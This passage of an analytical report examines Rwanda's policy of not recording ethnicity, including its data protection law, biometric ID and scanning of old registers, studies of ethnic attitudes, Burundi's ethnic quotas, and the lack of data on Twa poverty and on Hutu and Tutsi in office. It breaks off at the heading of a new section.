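"Historically marginalised" reveals more, because officials use the phrase mainly for the Twa. The 2003 constitution required the president to ensure that such communities were represented when appointing some senators. In 2007, under government pressure, a Twa organisation whose French name described its members as indigenous renamed itself the Rwandan Community of Potters, after a traditional Twa craft. *Transitional justice and redress for racial injustices* (2024) argues that the government preserves injustices against the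 Twa by denying their ethnic identity. The phrase also does little to protect their privacy, since a list of "historically marginalised" people would identify Twa almost as clearly as a list headed "Twa".

### What the data protection law permits

In October 2021, Rwanda adopted a general data protection law, the *Law relating to the protection of personal data and privacy* (Official Gazette, 2021). It defines sensitive personal data as information that reveals, among other things, a person's race, social origin, health, religious beliefs, political opinion, biometric information or family details. The definition does not mention ethnicity, but a court would probably count it as "race", the word on the later colonial identity papers. If the RPF is right that the groups began as differences of wealth and status, "social origin" would fit as well.

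The law does not forbid all use of such data. An online copy, Arxia's *Rwanda's law on the protection of personal data and privacy (DPP Law)*, gives five grounds on which an organisation may use it:

- the person consents;
- the organisation needs the data to meet a legal obligation or to give effect to the person's legal rights;
- someone's vital interests are at stake;
- the data is necessary for medicine or public health;
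- the data is necessary for archiving in the public interest, research or statistics.

Organisations must also protect the data, where appropriate by storing it separately, encrypting it or replacing names with codes.

On paper, the data protection law allows the statistics institute to run a survey that asks about ethnicity, and an employer to audit a hiring program with labels that applicants have agreed to provide. The obstacles are the government's policy and the speech laws. One weakness of the data protection law is that its supervisory authority, in the definitions that Arxia reproduces, is the public authority in charge of cyber security, so one state body has to police the others.

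### Digital identity and the old registers

Rwanda is replacing its identity cards with a biometric system. Registration began in October 2025, and by mid-August 2026 more than eight million people had registered, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). The government plans to phase out the current cards in June 2027. In October 2026 it approved about $19 million more in World Bank financing for digital identity and related projects, according to Macdonald's *New World Bank funding to support Rwanda's digital ID rollout, CRVS digitization* (2026).

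Staff photograph people and scan their fingerprints and irises. In an earlier progress report, allAfrica's *Rwanda*, the head of the identity agency said they also record names, parents' names, date and place of birth, nationality, addresses and contact details. She said only the iris scan was a new biometric, since the existing system already used fingerprints and faces. According to Kamanzi, the new system holds no ethnicity data. When a bank asks for someone's details, the person receives a request by phone, can approve or refuse it, and can later see who has looked at the record.

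According to Kamanzi, the system's designers argue that the danger in 1994 came from uncontrolled access to data, not from mass collection. Consent and access logs protect people against a curious bank clerk, but much less against a government that runs the system and can change its rules. Kamanzi acknowledges that a future government could use the photographs, fingerprints and iris scans. Binda (2023), in *Digital Identity in Rwanda*, argues more generally that digital identity programmes create an inherent imbalance of power between a state and its people.

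Biometrics do not show whether someone is Hutu or Tutsi. A guard who scanned a traveller's fingerprint could identify the traveller, but would learn their group only if the record included it or was linked to another that did. Such links are becoming easier to make. Digital registration and national identification connect people to more than 200 services, according to Bloomberg Philanthropies' *How Rwanda's Digital Civil Registration Reform is Transforming Health Policies and Outcomes*. Vital Strategies, a public-health organisation, describes a central population registry and systems that share data in real time.

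The civil registers are the most likely source of old ethnic labels. In 2023 the government invited bids to scan every register from 1962 to 2020, so that staff could search them when enrolling people for the digital identity. Biometric Update's *Rwanda seeks contractor to digitize civil registration archiving system* puts the total at 40,000 to 45,000 books with 10 to 12 million records. Some of those books record ethnicity, including the birth registers that Piton examined. The scans will include it unless contractors cover the ethnicity columns.

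An entry on a scanned page is harder to exploit than a searchable list, because someone has to open the image and read it. But the identity agency also links parents to their children in what its head calls "family trees", and before 1994 Rwandans normally took their father's ethnicity. Someone could therefore use the entry for a boy born in 1982 to label all his children, even though their own records have never included ethnicity. With linked records, the officials in Gitarama who had to change one family's papers back to Tutsi in 1987 could have found most of its members in a single search.

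Biometrics would also make a label harder to escape. Some Tutsi survived in 1994 with Hutu identity cards or altered ones, but they could not have changed a central record tied to their fingerprints.

This risk is smaller than the one the old card posed, because the new system would expose people only if officials deliberately put the labels back. Officials would also have to fill gaps, since Rwanda lost many of its old files. The risk is closer to the one posed by the communes' registers, except that an official could search the whole country at once. Covering the ethnicity columns before the scans enter the database would remove much of this risk and still leave staff the names, dates and parents they need to enrol people.

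## Ethnic relations in Rwanda since the change, compared with Burundi

Rwanda has had no large-scale killing between Hutu and Tutsi inside its borders since the late 1990s, when the army put down an insurgency in the north-west. The government credits its policy of national unity, which includes leaving ethnicity out of the census. This claim is hard to check, partly because the government does not normally let researchers ask people whether they are Hutu or Tutsi. One of the few quantitative studies measured the effect of government radio on ethnic attitudes. Burundi, Rwanda's southern neighbour, offers a comparison because its leaders ended a war between the same groups by recognising both in the constitution.

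### Government radio and ethnic attitudes

Radio is the main source of news in rural Rwanda, but hills block the state station, Radio Rwanda, in some villages and not in others nearby. *Erasing Ethnicity?* (Blouin and Mukand, 2019) uses these gaps to estimate how the station's message of national unity affects attitudes to the other ethnic group.

In 2013 and 2014 their team recruited 438 farmers from 52 villages. They calculated each village's signal strength from transmitter positions and terrain, and found that just under half of the farmers lived within range. They then compared villages in the same district, adjusting for differences such as distance from towns and transmitters, and whether a village could receive the extremist station RTLM in 1994. In a follow-up survey of 154 participants, those within range were about 40 percentage points more likely to listen to Radio Rwanda regularly.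 A research assistant who listened to more than 50 hours of broadcasts found that Radio Rwanda was over five times as likely as private stations to discuss national identity positively.

Blouin and Mukand could not ask farmers about their ethnicity, so they asked about income from aid programmes, including whether each farmer was eligible for the state's fund for genocide survivors. They treated the 28% who were eligible as Tutsi. Eligibility is a good but imperfect proxy, since it could miss Tutsi who had grown up in exile. They argue that misclassification would explain their results only if it varied with radio coverage, and they found no sign that it did.

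The researchers' main measure of how much ethnicity mattered to people was a task disguised as a memory test. An enumerator showed each farmer photographs of four Hutu men and four Tutsi men, and read out a neutral statement about each, such as that he liked long walks. A few minutes later the enumerator repeated the statements and paid the farmer 100 francs for each one matched to the right photograph. The researchers were interested in the mistakes, because people who mentally sort others by ethnicity should tend to confuse one Tutsi with another Tutsi rather than with a Hutu. When someone guessing at random made a mistake, they would choose a man from the same group as the right one about 43% of the time, because three of the seven wrong photographs show men from that group.

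The farmers also chose five strangers in the room as partners for a task that meant spending time together and answered two survey questions about trust. The researchers could not mention ethnicity, so the questions referred to "your own community" and "other communities", and some farmers may have been thinking of something other than ethnicity.

Finally, the farmers played a trust game in pairs. One player received 600 francs, about a day's wage, and could send any part of it to the other, a stranger. The enumerator doubled that amount, and the stranger decided how much to return, so sending a lot paid off only if the stranger was fair.

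| Measure | Average in villages without Radio Rwanda | Estimated difference in villages with it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of memory mistakes that confused two men of the same group | 86% | 10–13 points lower |
| Share of chosen partners from the other group | 42% | 16–17 points higher |
| Trust in "other communities", on a scale from 1 to 4 | 2.92 | 0.25–0.27 higher |
| Money sent in private to a stranger from the other group | 325 francs | 149–169 francs higher |

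In the trust game, farmers within range of the station sent almost 50% more than other farmers to strangers from the other group, but no more to strangers from their own. Only 92 people played the private version of the game with someone from the other group, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 45 to 250 francs. The result also depends on statistical adjustments. In the raw averages, farmers within range sent less money than the others. They sent more only after the researchers compared villages in the same district and adjusted for distances to towns and transmitters. These adjustments make sense because villages near a transmitter differ from remote ones in many ways, but the result is less secure than one from a randomised experiment.

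The station had not erased ethnicity either. Even after subtracting the station's estimated effect, about three-quarters of the memory mistakes were between men of the same group, far more than guessing would produce. Some of these mistakes may have come from physical resemblance, because the researchers chose men who looked typical of their group.

The study measured exposure to radio, not the removal of a census question. All 52 villages had the same census forms, identity cards and laws on ethnic speech. If dropping the question changed attitudes, it could have done so in every village, and comparing villages with and without a radio signal would not detect the change.

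### Whether people were pretending

Critics of the government doubt that relations have improved. Blouin and Mukand quote the political scientist Susan Thomson, who attributes the change in behaviour to "ritualized dissimulation and strategic compliance". Another researcher, Bert Ingelaere, calls the change cosmetic and argues that Rwandans hide what they feel and pretend to get along so that officials leave them alone.

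Blouin and Mukand designed the trust game partly to test this. A die roll decided whether each farmer played in private or in public. In the public version, an enumerator wrote the farmer's decision on a poster for the other participants to see. People who hide their distrust out of fear should send more money when others are watching. Farmers in villages without Radio Rwanda did so, sending over 25% more in public than in private. In villages with the station, the two amounts were similar. Blouin and Mukand conclude that the broadcasts led people to behave in private as they already did in public.

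They also point to the memory test, which would have been difficult to fake because farmers thought it tested their memory and they earned money for correct answers.

This answers the critics well, but not completely. The gap between public and private offers was not statistically reliable in every version of the analysis. Blouin and Mukand also acknowledge that farmers within range may have been less confident that the private game was really private. The government had approved the study, and a village representative had supplied the list from which the team drew participants. The memory test avoids most of these problems, so it is the strongest evidence that the change was sincere.

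Blouin and Mukand urge caution about how far their findings apply. They did not measure whether the effects last, and they suggest that a change of government could reverse them. They also think attitudes may be much easier to change in a country without free media.

### The official surveys

Government surveys report almost complete reconciliation. The National Unity and Reconciliation Commission's *Rwanda Reconciliation Barometer 2020* (2020) put the level at 94.7%, up from 92.5% in 2015 and 82.3% in 2010. The headline figure averages the views of 12,600 people on six broad subjects, some of which have little to do with ethnic relations. It covers "trust among Rwandans", but also the performance of leaders and the fair distribution of roads, water and electricity.

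The 2020 report shows "ethnic and other divisive stereotypes" falling from 27.9% in 2015 to 1.8%, but the two figures come from different questions. The earlier surveys asked whether some Rwandans still viewed themselves and others through ethnic lenses. In 2020 the commission instead used the share of people who disagreed that Rwandans see themselves as Rwandans first. Someone could easily believe both that most Rwandans put their nationality first and that some still judge their neighbours by ethnicity.

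The latest survey included a question closer to the original one. According to *Unity, reconciliation rise to 95 percent* (2025), an article in the Rwandan newspaper The New Times, the overall score rose to 95.3%, but 38% of the 12,300 respondents said that some people still held ethnic-based or discriminatory ideologies. Both results can be true, since a person can live in a friendly village and know of a few bigots, but they suggest that the 1.8% figure greatly understated ethnic prejudice.

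A more basic objection is that people may not feel free to answer honestly. The government that runs the surveys also enforces the laws on ethnic speech, so a respondent who admits to distrusting Hutu or Tutsi takes a risk for no benefit. The commission reports that the share of respondents who said some Rwandans still spread genocide ideology and divisive politics fell from 25.8% in 2015 to 8.6% in 2020, and it partly credits the laws against them. Those laws may have reduced the ideology, but they may also have made people less willing to mention it.

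The score for citizens' participation in government fell from 89% to 83.1% between 2015 and 2020, and some people complained about local leaders who ignored their problems, which makes it less likely that respondents simply agreed with every statement. But complaining about a local official is safer than talking about ethnicity, and the results of the public trust game suggest that many Rwandans behave better towards the other group when someone is watching. The surveys are therefore weak evidence of what people privately think about ethnicity.

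### Commemoration

Rwanda's policy of not recognizing ethnicity has a large exception. For 100 days every year, starting in April, the country commemorates the genocide and people discuss ethnic identity openly. *Constructing identity through commemoration* (Baldwin, 2019) describes speeches, marches, songs and burials of newly discovered bodies. Signs on shops, ministries and homes name the Tutsi as the victims. For the rest of the year, the official slogan is *Ndi Umunyarwanda*, "I am Rwandan".

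Baldwin interviewed 38 people in 2017 and observed nine commemoration events. Baldwin concluded from the interviews that the commemoration was creating a "survivor nationalism", in which "survivor" had become another word for "Tutsi". Some people who called themselves survivors had been abroad in 1994, and others were students who had not yet been born. Baldwin argues that this usage makes everyone else a "non-survivor", which implies that they are Hutu and therefore perpetrators. People rarely say this about a particular person, because the taboo on assigning individuals to a group holds even during the commemoration.

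Most of the interviewees were survivors. Baldwin met many of them through other survivors and had extreme difficulty finding anyone else to interview. The article is therefore much better evidence of how survivors around the capital talk than of how Hutu feel. Still, it shows that Rwandans born after the genocide have grown up with ethnic categories. The state stopped counting Hutu and Tutsi, but it reminds people every year that the genocide targeted one of these groups, because it could hardly commemorate the genocide honestly otherwise.

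### Burundi's settlement

Burundi's population is about 85% Hutu and 14% Tutsi (Vandeginste and Raffoul, 2023), similar to Rwanda's. Belgium ruled the two countries together until 1962. After independence, Tutsi dominated Burundi's government and army, while Hutu politicians governed Rwanda. Several rounds of ethnic massacres followed. In October 1993, Tutsi officers assassinated Melchior Ndadaye, who had been elected Burundi's first Hutu president that year, and the country fell into civil war.

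The RPF won its war outright and could impose its own policy on ethnicity. In Burundi neither side won, so they had to negotiate. The Tutsi minority feared for its safety under simple majority rule, especially after the genocide in Rwanda. Hutu negotiators wanted a share of the army that Tutsi officers had used to overturn the 1993 election. The two sides signed a peace agreement in August 2000 in Arusha, Tanzania, where Rwanda's failed agreement had been negotiated seven years earlier. The 2005 constitution turned the Burundian agreement into ethnic quotas.

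| Institution | Quota under the 2005 constitution |
|---|---|
| Council of ministers | 60% Hutu, 40% Tutsi |
| National Assembly | 60% Hutu, 40% Tutsi, plus three Twa |
| Senate | 50% Hutu, 50% Tutsi, plus three Twa |
| Army and police | 50% Hutu, 50% Tutsi |
| Heads of communes | No more than 67% from one group |
| State-owned companies | 60% Hutu, 40% Tutsi |

Vandeginste (2014), in *Governing ethnicity after genocide*, contrasts Burundi's "ethnic power-sharing" with Rwanda's "ethnic amnesia". Critics often object that such power-sharing makes ethnic divisions permanent, because politicians compete to represent their own group. Burundi's negotiators tried to prevent this through the electoral system. Parties must put forward mixed lists, with no more than two of any three consecutive candidates from the same group. If the results still miss the quotas, the electoral commission appoints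 extra members.

The main Tutsi parties opposed mixed lists. They feared Hutu-led parties would fill the Tutsi seats with people whom few Tutsi supported, and proposed that each group elect its own representatives. The mediators refused because they thought separate electorates would deepen the division.

Baldwin suggests that a government might prefer not to recognise ethnic groups because this discourages politicians from mobilising people along ethnic lines. Baldwin reads a 2017 study by Elisabeth King and Cyrus Samii as strong evidence of this effect in countries without many ethnic groups. The effect would benefit a government led by members of a minority, as Rwanda's is. But a policy can keep ethnicity out of politics without making people trust each other.

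Vandeginste (2014), in *Political Representation of Minorities as Collateral Damage or Gain*, points out that Burundi's system guarantees the Twa political representation, whereas Rwanda's focus on common citizenship prevents them from claiming recognition as a group. Rwanda's rule on appointing senators from "historically marginalised" communities does not name the Twa.

### What the quotas achieved

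Vandeginste and Raffoul report that Burundi has had no large-scale violence between Hutu and Tutsi since 2005, and that ethnicity has become less important in its politics. The ruling party, the CNDD-FDD, began as a Hutu rebel movement, but after the 2020 elections 39 of its 86 National Assembly members were Tutsi. The party's main rival also came from a Hutu rebel group, so elections no longer pit a Hutu party against a Tutsi one.

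Burundi has still had political violence. In April 2015 President Pierre Nkurunziza sought a third term, which Human Rights Watch's *Bye bye Arusha Accords as Burundi solidifies one party rule* (2025) describes as a violation of the Arusha agreement. Mass protests followed, and the government repressed them violently. Some ruling-party leaders returned to ethnic rhetoric, and some opponents warned of a coming genocide. Vandeginste and Raffoul think neither the rhetoric nor the warnings had much lasting effect, because both the opposition and the victims included Hutu and Tutsi.

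The ruling party has also found ways around the quotas. Since 2009, members of parliament who disobey their party have lost their seats, so Tutsi members cannot easily defend interests that the party opposes. An informal group of generals, all Hutu former rebels, makes many of the important decisions. The party's youth wing, part of which has become a feared militia, is outside the quota system. The 2018 constitution extended ethnic quotas to the judiciary but removed them from the intelligence service. It also ended the two-thirds majority rule that had given Tutsi deputies a veto in the National Assembly.

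Burundi's constitution names the groups, so critics can count each group's members in government. *Trois ans au pouvoir* (2023), by the Burundian human rights organisation Ligue Iteka, reports that eight of the 12 people it surveyed in the presidency in 2021 were Hutu and four were Tutsi. By 2023 the figures were 24 Hutu and two Tutsi, and all 26 belonged to the ruling party. These are small numbers from one office, but someone would need this sort of evidence to show that a group was losing representation.

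However, Burundi does not count ethnic groups in its general population. According to the Burundi Times' *UN reviews Burundi's Ethnic Quota System amid progress reports*, the country rapporteur of the UN Committee on the Elimination of Racial Discrimination said in November 2025 that Burundi's censuses contained no data on ethnicity, which made it difficult to track inequalities affecting groups such as the Twa. The committee had asked the government for population figures by ethnic origin, based on the 2024 census. Without such figures, even the size of the Hutu majority is an estimate, which one UN expert put at roughly 80% rather than 85%.

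### The quota review

The 2018 constitution gave the Senate five years to decide whether to keep the quotas. The Burundian Senate (2023) opened its review on 31 July 2023 and held public hearings around the country. At one hearing, at least three-quarters of the participants wanted to keep the quotas, according to the state news agency ABP. They argued that the Arusha agreement had brought security and that abolishing the quotas hastily could renew violence. Opponents say that ethnicity is a colonial invention and that Burundians are a single people, which is close to the official view in Rwanda.

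Vandeginste and Raffoul criticise the Senate for relying on opinions without also collecting data on what the quotas had achieved. They also doubt its independence, because the ruling party held 34 of the 36 elected seats.

The outcome of the review is unclear, but the quotas remained in place at least until the Senate election of July 2025. International IDEA's *Burundi* (2025) reports that each of the five provinces elected one Hutu and one Tutsi senator, and that three Twa senators joined them. The result met the ethnic quotas exactly, but the ruling party took all 13 seats.

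### Why neither country isolates the effect of labels

Rwanda removed ethnic labels and Burundi kept them, but the two countries differ in too many other ways for a comparison to isolate the effect of the labels. Burundi's settlement named the groups, but it also brought former rebels into the army and the government, and those jobs may have done more to keep the peace than the ethnic categories did. Neither country now publishes census counts of Hutu and Tutsi, so comparing them also cannot show what a census question does.

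Several other changes could explain the peace in Rwanda even if removing ethnicity from the census had no effect. The RPF's victory drove the organisers of the genocide and their army out of the country. The government that followed closely watches villages and punishes dissent, which would make violence hard to organise under any policy on ethnicity. The *gacaca* courts tried people accused of taking part in the genocide. The economy also grew, giving people more to lose from another war. These changes all happened nationwide within a few years, so nobody can separate their effects by looking at national trends.

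The timing does not support the census as an explanation either. The government had regained control of the north-west about four years before enumerators used the new form. Rwanda removed ethnicity from identity cards earlier, in the mid-1990s, so that change could have contributed more, but it came after the RPF's victory.

Official silence about ethnicity did not prevent violence in Burundi. *Rwanda: Ethnic amnesia as a cover for ethnocracy* notes that Burundi also outlawed references to ethnicity, particularly under President Jean-Baptiste Bagaza, who ruled from 1976 to 1987, when Tutsi dominated the state. The article argues that the silence helped to hide this domination and that Rwanda's present policy does the same. Burundi's civil war began six years after Bagaza's rule ended. This does not prove that the ban caused the war, since Burundi's Hutu had other reasons for anger. Burundi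 later went two decades without large-scale ethnic violence under a constitution that named the groups.

Peace within Rwanda's borders is also an incomplete measure of the country's ethnic relations, because its leaders may have moved part of the ethnic conflict abroad rather than ended it. Some of those who carried out the genocide fled to what is now the Democratic Republic of the Congo and formed an armed group there that is still active. Amnesty International's *The State of the World's Human Rights; Rwanda 2025* cites UN experts who concluded that Rwanda had provided "critical" support in the conflict in eastern Congo, where the M23 rebels, led mainly by Congolese Tutsi, are fighting the government.

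The government removed ethnicity from census forms everywhere at once, so researchers cannot test the effect by comparing districts that kept it with districts that did not. Blouin and Mukand could make a similar comparison for radio because its coverage was uneven.

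## Inequality that Rwanda's official statistics cannot show

Rwanda publishes detailed figures on poverty. De Schutter (2026), the UN's special rapporteur on extreme poverty, reports in *Visit to Rwanda* that 27.4% of Rwandans were poor in 2024. The rate was 31.6% in the countryside, 16.7% in towns and 37.4% in the Western Province. The household survey behind these figures cannot give a rate for Hutu, Tutsi or Twa. People comparing the groups have relied on small surveys and village visits, or have themselves worked out the ethnicity of individual officials.

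### What surveys and visits found about the Twa

By most accounts, the Twa are the poorest of the three groups. Twa organisations say the Twa's ancestors hunted and gathered in Rwanda's forests until farms, and later national parks, displaced them. McDougall (2011) gives one of the fullest accounts of their situation in *Report of the Independent Expert on Minority Issues, Gay McDougall*, which the UN published after her week-long official visit early that year.

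The most-quoted figure on Twa schooling, that only 23% of Twa could read and write, comes from a January 2004 survey by the main Twa organisation, now called the Rwandan Community of Potters. The survey's title describes the people surveyed as households that benefited from the organisation's work, so they may have differed from other Twa. In research by Minority Rights Group in 2008 and 2009, 54% of the Twa women and girls interviewed had never been to school. McDougall's report does not give the size of either sample.

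More than a decade later, the advocacy group Unrepresented Nations and Peoples Organization (UNPO, 2015) was still comparing the 23% literacy rate for Twa with a rate of 52% for all Rwandans. Both figures were probably out of date by then. The official adult literacy rate was 73% in 2017 and 76% in 2024. Twa literacy may have risen too, but no official series shows whether it did.

The evidence on health and land is mostly descriptive. The Community of Potters told McDougall that, according to its research, the share of Twa with health insurance was falling. In Bwiza, a Twa community near Kigali, residents described high infant mortality and a shrinking population, and McDougall saw children with obvious signs of malnutrition. Many Twa had no land and lived by farm labour, pottery or begging, but McDougall could not report what proportion did.

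McDougall's impressions also depended on who had arranged the visit. In communities she visited with Twa and other non-governmental organisations, families lived on steep hillsides in shelters made of sticks, grass and plastic sheeting. In villages she visited with two official commissions, Twa families had tin-roofed houses and plots of land, and were generally satisfied with schools and health care. Both descriptions may be accurate, but neither shows which conditions were typical, because the villages were not chosen at random.

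Even the number of Twa is uncertain. A 2011 government strategy put the "historically marginalised" at 25,000 to 30,000. *State of the World's Minorities and Indigenous Peoples 2012* (2012) gave about 33,000 Twa and called this roughly 1% of the population. But Rwanda had about 10.5 million people at the time, so 33,000 would be 0.3%, and 1% would be about 105,000.

Any judgement about whether Twa are fairly represented depends on which population estimate is used. Twa representatives told McDougall that only about a dozen of some 3,500 local officials were Twa, or 0.34%. If Twa make up 1% of the population, they held about a third of the posts that their numbers would suggest. If they make up 0.3%, they held roughly their share. Candidates also needed six years of schooling, which ruled out many Twa and is another reason to suspect exclusion. But the number of Twa officials cannot establish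 exclusion without a reliable count of the Twa population.

There is strong evidence that some Twa communities were extremely poor in 2011, but only weak evidence of how many were or what has changed since. When De Schutter met Twa in May 2025, they described poor housing, hunger and school costs they could not afford. A UN Human Rights Council compilation (2026) lists the Twa among the groups that a UN committee considers held back by structural inequality and discrimination.

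### Requests for data and Rwanda's replies

The UN Committee on the Elimination of Racial Discrimination (CERD) reviews how countries apply the treaty against racial discrimination, and it has repeatedly asked Rwanda for statistics. In 2011 Rwanda replied that it could not compile ethnic data because all Rwandans belonged to one ethnic group, and that "Hutu", "Tutsi" and "Twa" referred to social classes. CERD noted the explanation but was concerned that Rwanda had supplied no figures on the make-up of its population.

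One committee member, Mr Amir, agreed with Rwanda that the groups did not meet the treaty's definition of ethnic groups, according to CERD's *Summary record of the 2083rd meeting* (2011). But a census can count social classes as well as ethnic groups, so this does not explain why Rwanda could not count them. At the same meeting, the justice minister, Tharcisse Karugarama, dismissed statistics about people removed from the forests as "all but arbitrary" because there was no way to corroborate them. Official data on the Twa could have helped corroborate them.

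The Ministry of Local Government, however, wanted such data. In its 2011 social protection strategy, it acknowledged that "little objective data" existed on the historically marginalised and promised to break down its monitoring of aid by sex, age, disability, ethnicity and survivor status. McDougall noticed that this promise contradicted official policy and urged the government to carry it out quickly.

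When CERD returned to the subject in 2016, a committee member argued that ethnic data let a state check whether all groups enjoy their rights equally (UN Geneva, 2016). In its conclusions, CERD regretted the lack of data on the "historically marginalised groups", in particular the Twa. That category was Rwanda's own, so Rwanda could not answer the criticism simply by denying that ethnic groups exist.

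In its latest reply, given in *Combined twenty-first to twenty-fourth reports submitted by Rwanda* (2025), the Rwandan government rules out "discriminatory specific socio-economic studies or data collection". It repeats its earlier position that Rwandans form one community, but adds that the genocide gives it a strong justification for not identifying members of ethnic groups. In support, it cites a 1990 CERD recommendation that a person's group should depend on self-identification "if no justification exists to the contrary".

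That recommendation is weak support because it concerns who decides which group a person belongs to, not whether a state should collect statistics. The appeal to the genocide is more persuasive than the claim that counting is impossible, since it gives a reason for choosing not to collect the data. But that reason applies more strongly to some records than to others. An anonymous survey of Twa living conditions would not give officials a list of Tutsi, and if the researchers destroyed the names, it would not leave a lasting list of Twa either.

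Rwanda's refusal to recognise the Twa as a group also affects their claims for compensation. CERD (2016) remained concerned that the Twa had been forcibly evicted from forest land and that Rwanda had tried to justify not compensating them. De Schutter found that non-recognition makes it harder for them to obtain redress, which supports Sentama's 2024 argument that it preserves injustices against them. If the law does not recognise a community that lost its forest, each family may have to prove its own loss, which is difficult for people who never held title to land. Twa organisations told McDougall that they had been accused of "divisionism" for making claims on behalf of the Twa.

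### Aid according to need

Rwanda's main answer to its critics is that it can help people because they are poor, whatever their group. Karugarama told CERD in 2011 that the state should protect all marginalised people, and that marginalisation depended on living conditions, not race. The government's 2025 report cites programmes like Girinka, which has given cows to more than 480,000 poor families, and school feeding, which has reached all primary, secondary and vocational pupils.

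This approach is reasonable in principle, because if Twa are poorer than other Rwandans, aid for the poorest should reach a larger share of them without anyone recording their ethnicity. A few of the Twa families whom McDougall met had received cows, and others had received help with tin roofs.

The rules for receiving aid can exclude the people who need it most. In 2011 Girinka was open only to poor families with more than 0.7 hectares of land, so landless Twa did not qualify. From December 2010 the government also required the demolition of thatched houses, which it meant to replace with iron-roofed ones. The rule applied to everyone, but Twa were especially likely to live in thatched houses. McDougall met people near Butare who said officials had demolished their homes before providing new ones. The ombudsman's office said that Twa benefited equally from the housing programme and had made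 no complaints. Twa representatives said that discrimination and a lack of confidence kept Twa from complaining. Counting how many Twa and other households lost a house, and how many got a new one, would have done much to settle the disagreement.

The way a programme chooses recipients can also disadvantage Twa, even when its rules do not. Rwanda's largest anti-poverty scheme, the Vision Umurenge Programme, now uses a social registry. Local workers visit households and fill in a questionnaire about their needs, the village chief draws up a list, and a community meeting approves it. De Schutter found this system "essentially sound" but saw a major gap in how it reaches the Twa. They usually do not attend the meetings, their neighbours treat them as outsiders, and there appeared to be no effort to tell them what they could claim. The neighbours who approve the list can know who is Twa even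 if the form does not record ethnicity.

De Schutter based this finding on interviews and gives no coverage rate for Twa. Without that rate, it is hard to tell whether Twa are less likely to receive aid, because the programme reaches only 27% of extremely poor households and a Twa family without aid may be among the majority who receive nothing. The national rate would not reveal their exclusion either. If Twa made up 3% of extremely poor households and none of them received aid, the programme could still reach 27% overall by reaching 27.8% of the others.

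Targeting aid by place or survivor status does not solve the problem. AIMPO (2021), a Twa rights organisation, describes Twa as living in scattered villages, with a few families in each. Aid for the poorest districts would therefore reach many other people and miss many Twa. The survivors' fund is for people harmed in the genocide, and losing a forest livelihood does not qualify someone for it.

Adding an ethnicity question to the national household survey would not produce a precise poverty rate for the Twa. If Twa are 0.3% of the population, a survey of 15,000 households would include only about 45 Twa households. Rwanda would need a census question, a special survey or a label in its aid records. UNPO (2012) proposed the last of these, asking the government to break down its data on poverty aid recipients by ethnicity. This would be close to a bias audit, though officials would need to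 keep the labels out of the village meetings.

Better data would not guarantee better treatment for the Twa. In 2007 a Senate commission reported, without ethnic statistics, that the people "disadvantaged throughout history", a phrase widely understood to mean the Twa, lacked land, adequate housing and income. Four years later, organisations working with the Twa told McDougall that little had changed. The government already knew that many Twa were in severe need, but group data would have let others check whether its programmes were reducing that need.

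### Counting Hutu and Tutsi in office

There is even less evidence on how the living standards of Hutu and Tutsi compare. McDougall cites a 2010 survey by a Kigali research institute in which 36.5% of respondents believed that ethnic injustices existed in the job market, the courts, public administration or services. Such beliefs do not show which group was disadvantaged or by how much. Outsiders have therefore focused on senior officials, whose names are public.

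The most systematic count comes from a Belgian-based yearbook on the region, whose compilers have listed office-holders and their ethnicity since the mid-1990s. They used public information and contacts inside Rwanda, and left out a person's ethnicity when they were unsure of it. In *Institutions in Burundi and Rwanda* (2016), de Roeck, Reyntjens and colleagues turned the lists into a dataset, resolving inconsistencies and filling in missing labels where they or their contacts could. Guariso, Ingelaere and Verpoorten used the same data to study political representation in *When ethnicity beats gender* (2018).

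US Embassy Kigali's *Ethnicity in Rwanda* (2008), a secret cable that later leaked, counts Hutu and Tutsi in 118 senior posts in ministries, public agencies and the security forces. It does not explain how the embassy decided who was Hutu or Tutsi.

| Source and year of count | Posts | Tutsi share |
|---|---|---|
| US Embassy Kigali, 2008 | 118 senior posts | About two-thirds |
| US Embassy Kigali, 2008 | 26 named cabinet members | 14 of 26 (54%) |
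| Guariso and colleagues, 2016 | Ministers | 13 of 21 (62%) |
| de Roeck and colleagues, 2016 | President, ministers and secretaries of state | 18 of 31 (58%) |
| de Roeck and colleagues, 2016 | Top army, police and intelligence posts | 89% |
| de Roeck and colleagues, 2016 | Senior judges and chief prosecutor | 75% |
| de Roeck and colleagues, 2016 | Provincial governors | 40% |

The sources are inconsistent in places. The embassy describes a 28-member cabinet split evenly between Hutu and Tutsi, but its list has only 26 names, 14 of them labelled Tutsi. De Roeck and colleagues write that Tutsi held all the top security posts after 2000, but put their share at 89% in 2016. Some percentages are also based on very few people. With five provinces, replacing one governor can change the Tutsi share of governors by 20 percentage points.

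Mislabelling is unlikely to explain the main result. If Tutsi were 15% of the population, a proportional share of the 31 executive posts in 2016 would be about five. For the true number to be that low, 13 of the 18 people labelled Tutsi would have to be Hutu, with no errors in the other direction. The claim that Tutsi held a majority of the posts is less certain, because three such errors would make it false.

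The population share is uncertain too. De Roeck and colleagues take their figure of 14% Tutsi from the CIA's *World Factbook*. Belgian officials recorded almost the same share in the 1930s, before the genocide and the flight and return of hundreds of thousands of refugees. But even if the Tutsi share were 30%, Tutsi would hold about nine executive posts under proportional representation, half the number that de Roeck and colleagues counted.

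These figures show that Tutsi were overrepresented, but not why. An auditor would want to know who sought each post and their qualifications, and nobody has that information. Membership of the RPF's exile network may have mattered as much as ethnicity. Former refugees held two of 22 executive posts in 1997 and 15 of 32 in 2015. According to the embassy, the security chiefs were generally English speakers who had grown up in Uganda. Tutsi who had lived in Rwanda through the genocide could have been poorly represented in these posts even though the Tutsi share was high.

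A count of posts does not measure power either. According to the cable, Hutu in senior jobs often had a Tutsi colleague or deputy who held the real authority. Its examples are the defence minister and the central bank governor. This may have been true, but it rests on diplomats' impressions. The counts by de Roeck and colleagues also leave out the Twa, because they classify people only as Hutu or Tutsi.

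Researchers have labelled ordinary Rwandans as well. For 412 life-history interviews, Guariso and colleagues avoided asking about ethnicity and instead used other categories common among Rwandans. They treated genocide survivors and returned refugees as Tutsi, and sorted Hutu by whether a *gacaca* court had accused or imprisoned them. To draw the sample, the team listed every household head in seven communities by name, with one of these categories for each. Such a list is a register of probable ethnicity, even if the team intended it only for research.

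Unofficial counting has produced records that are in some ways worse than a census table. In the 1991 census, people could state their own ethnicity, and the published results contained no names. The embassy's list gives names, with ethnic labels that other people assigned. It also labels Karugarama, who told CERD that ethnic groups had never existed in Rwanda. The ministers could not dispute their labels while the cable was secret. After the leak, a minister could correct a label only by declaring an ethnicity in public, which government policy strongly discourages.

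## Group data turned to other uses

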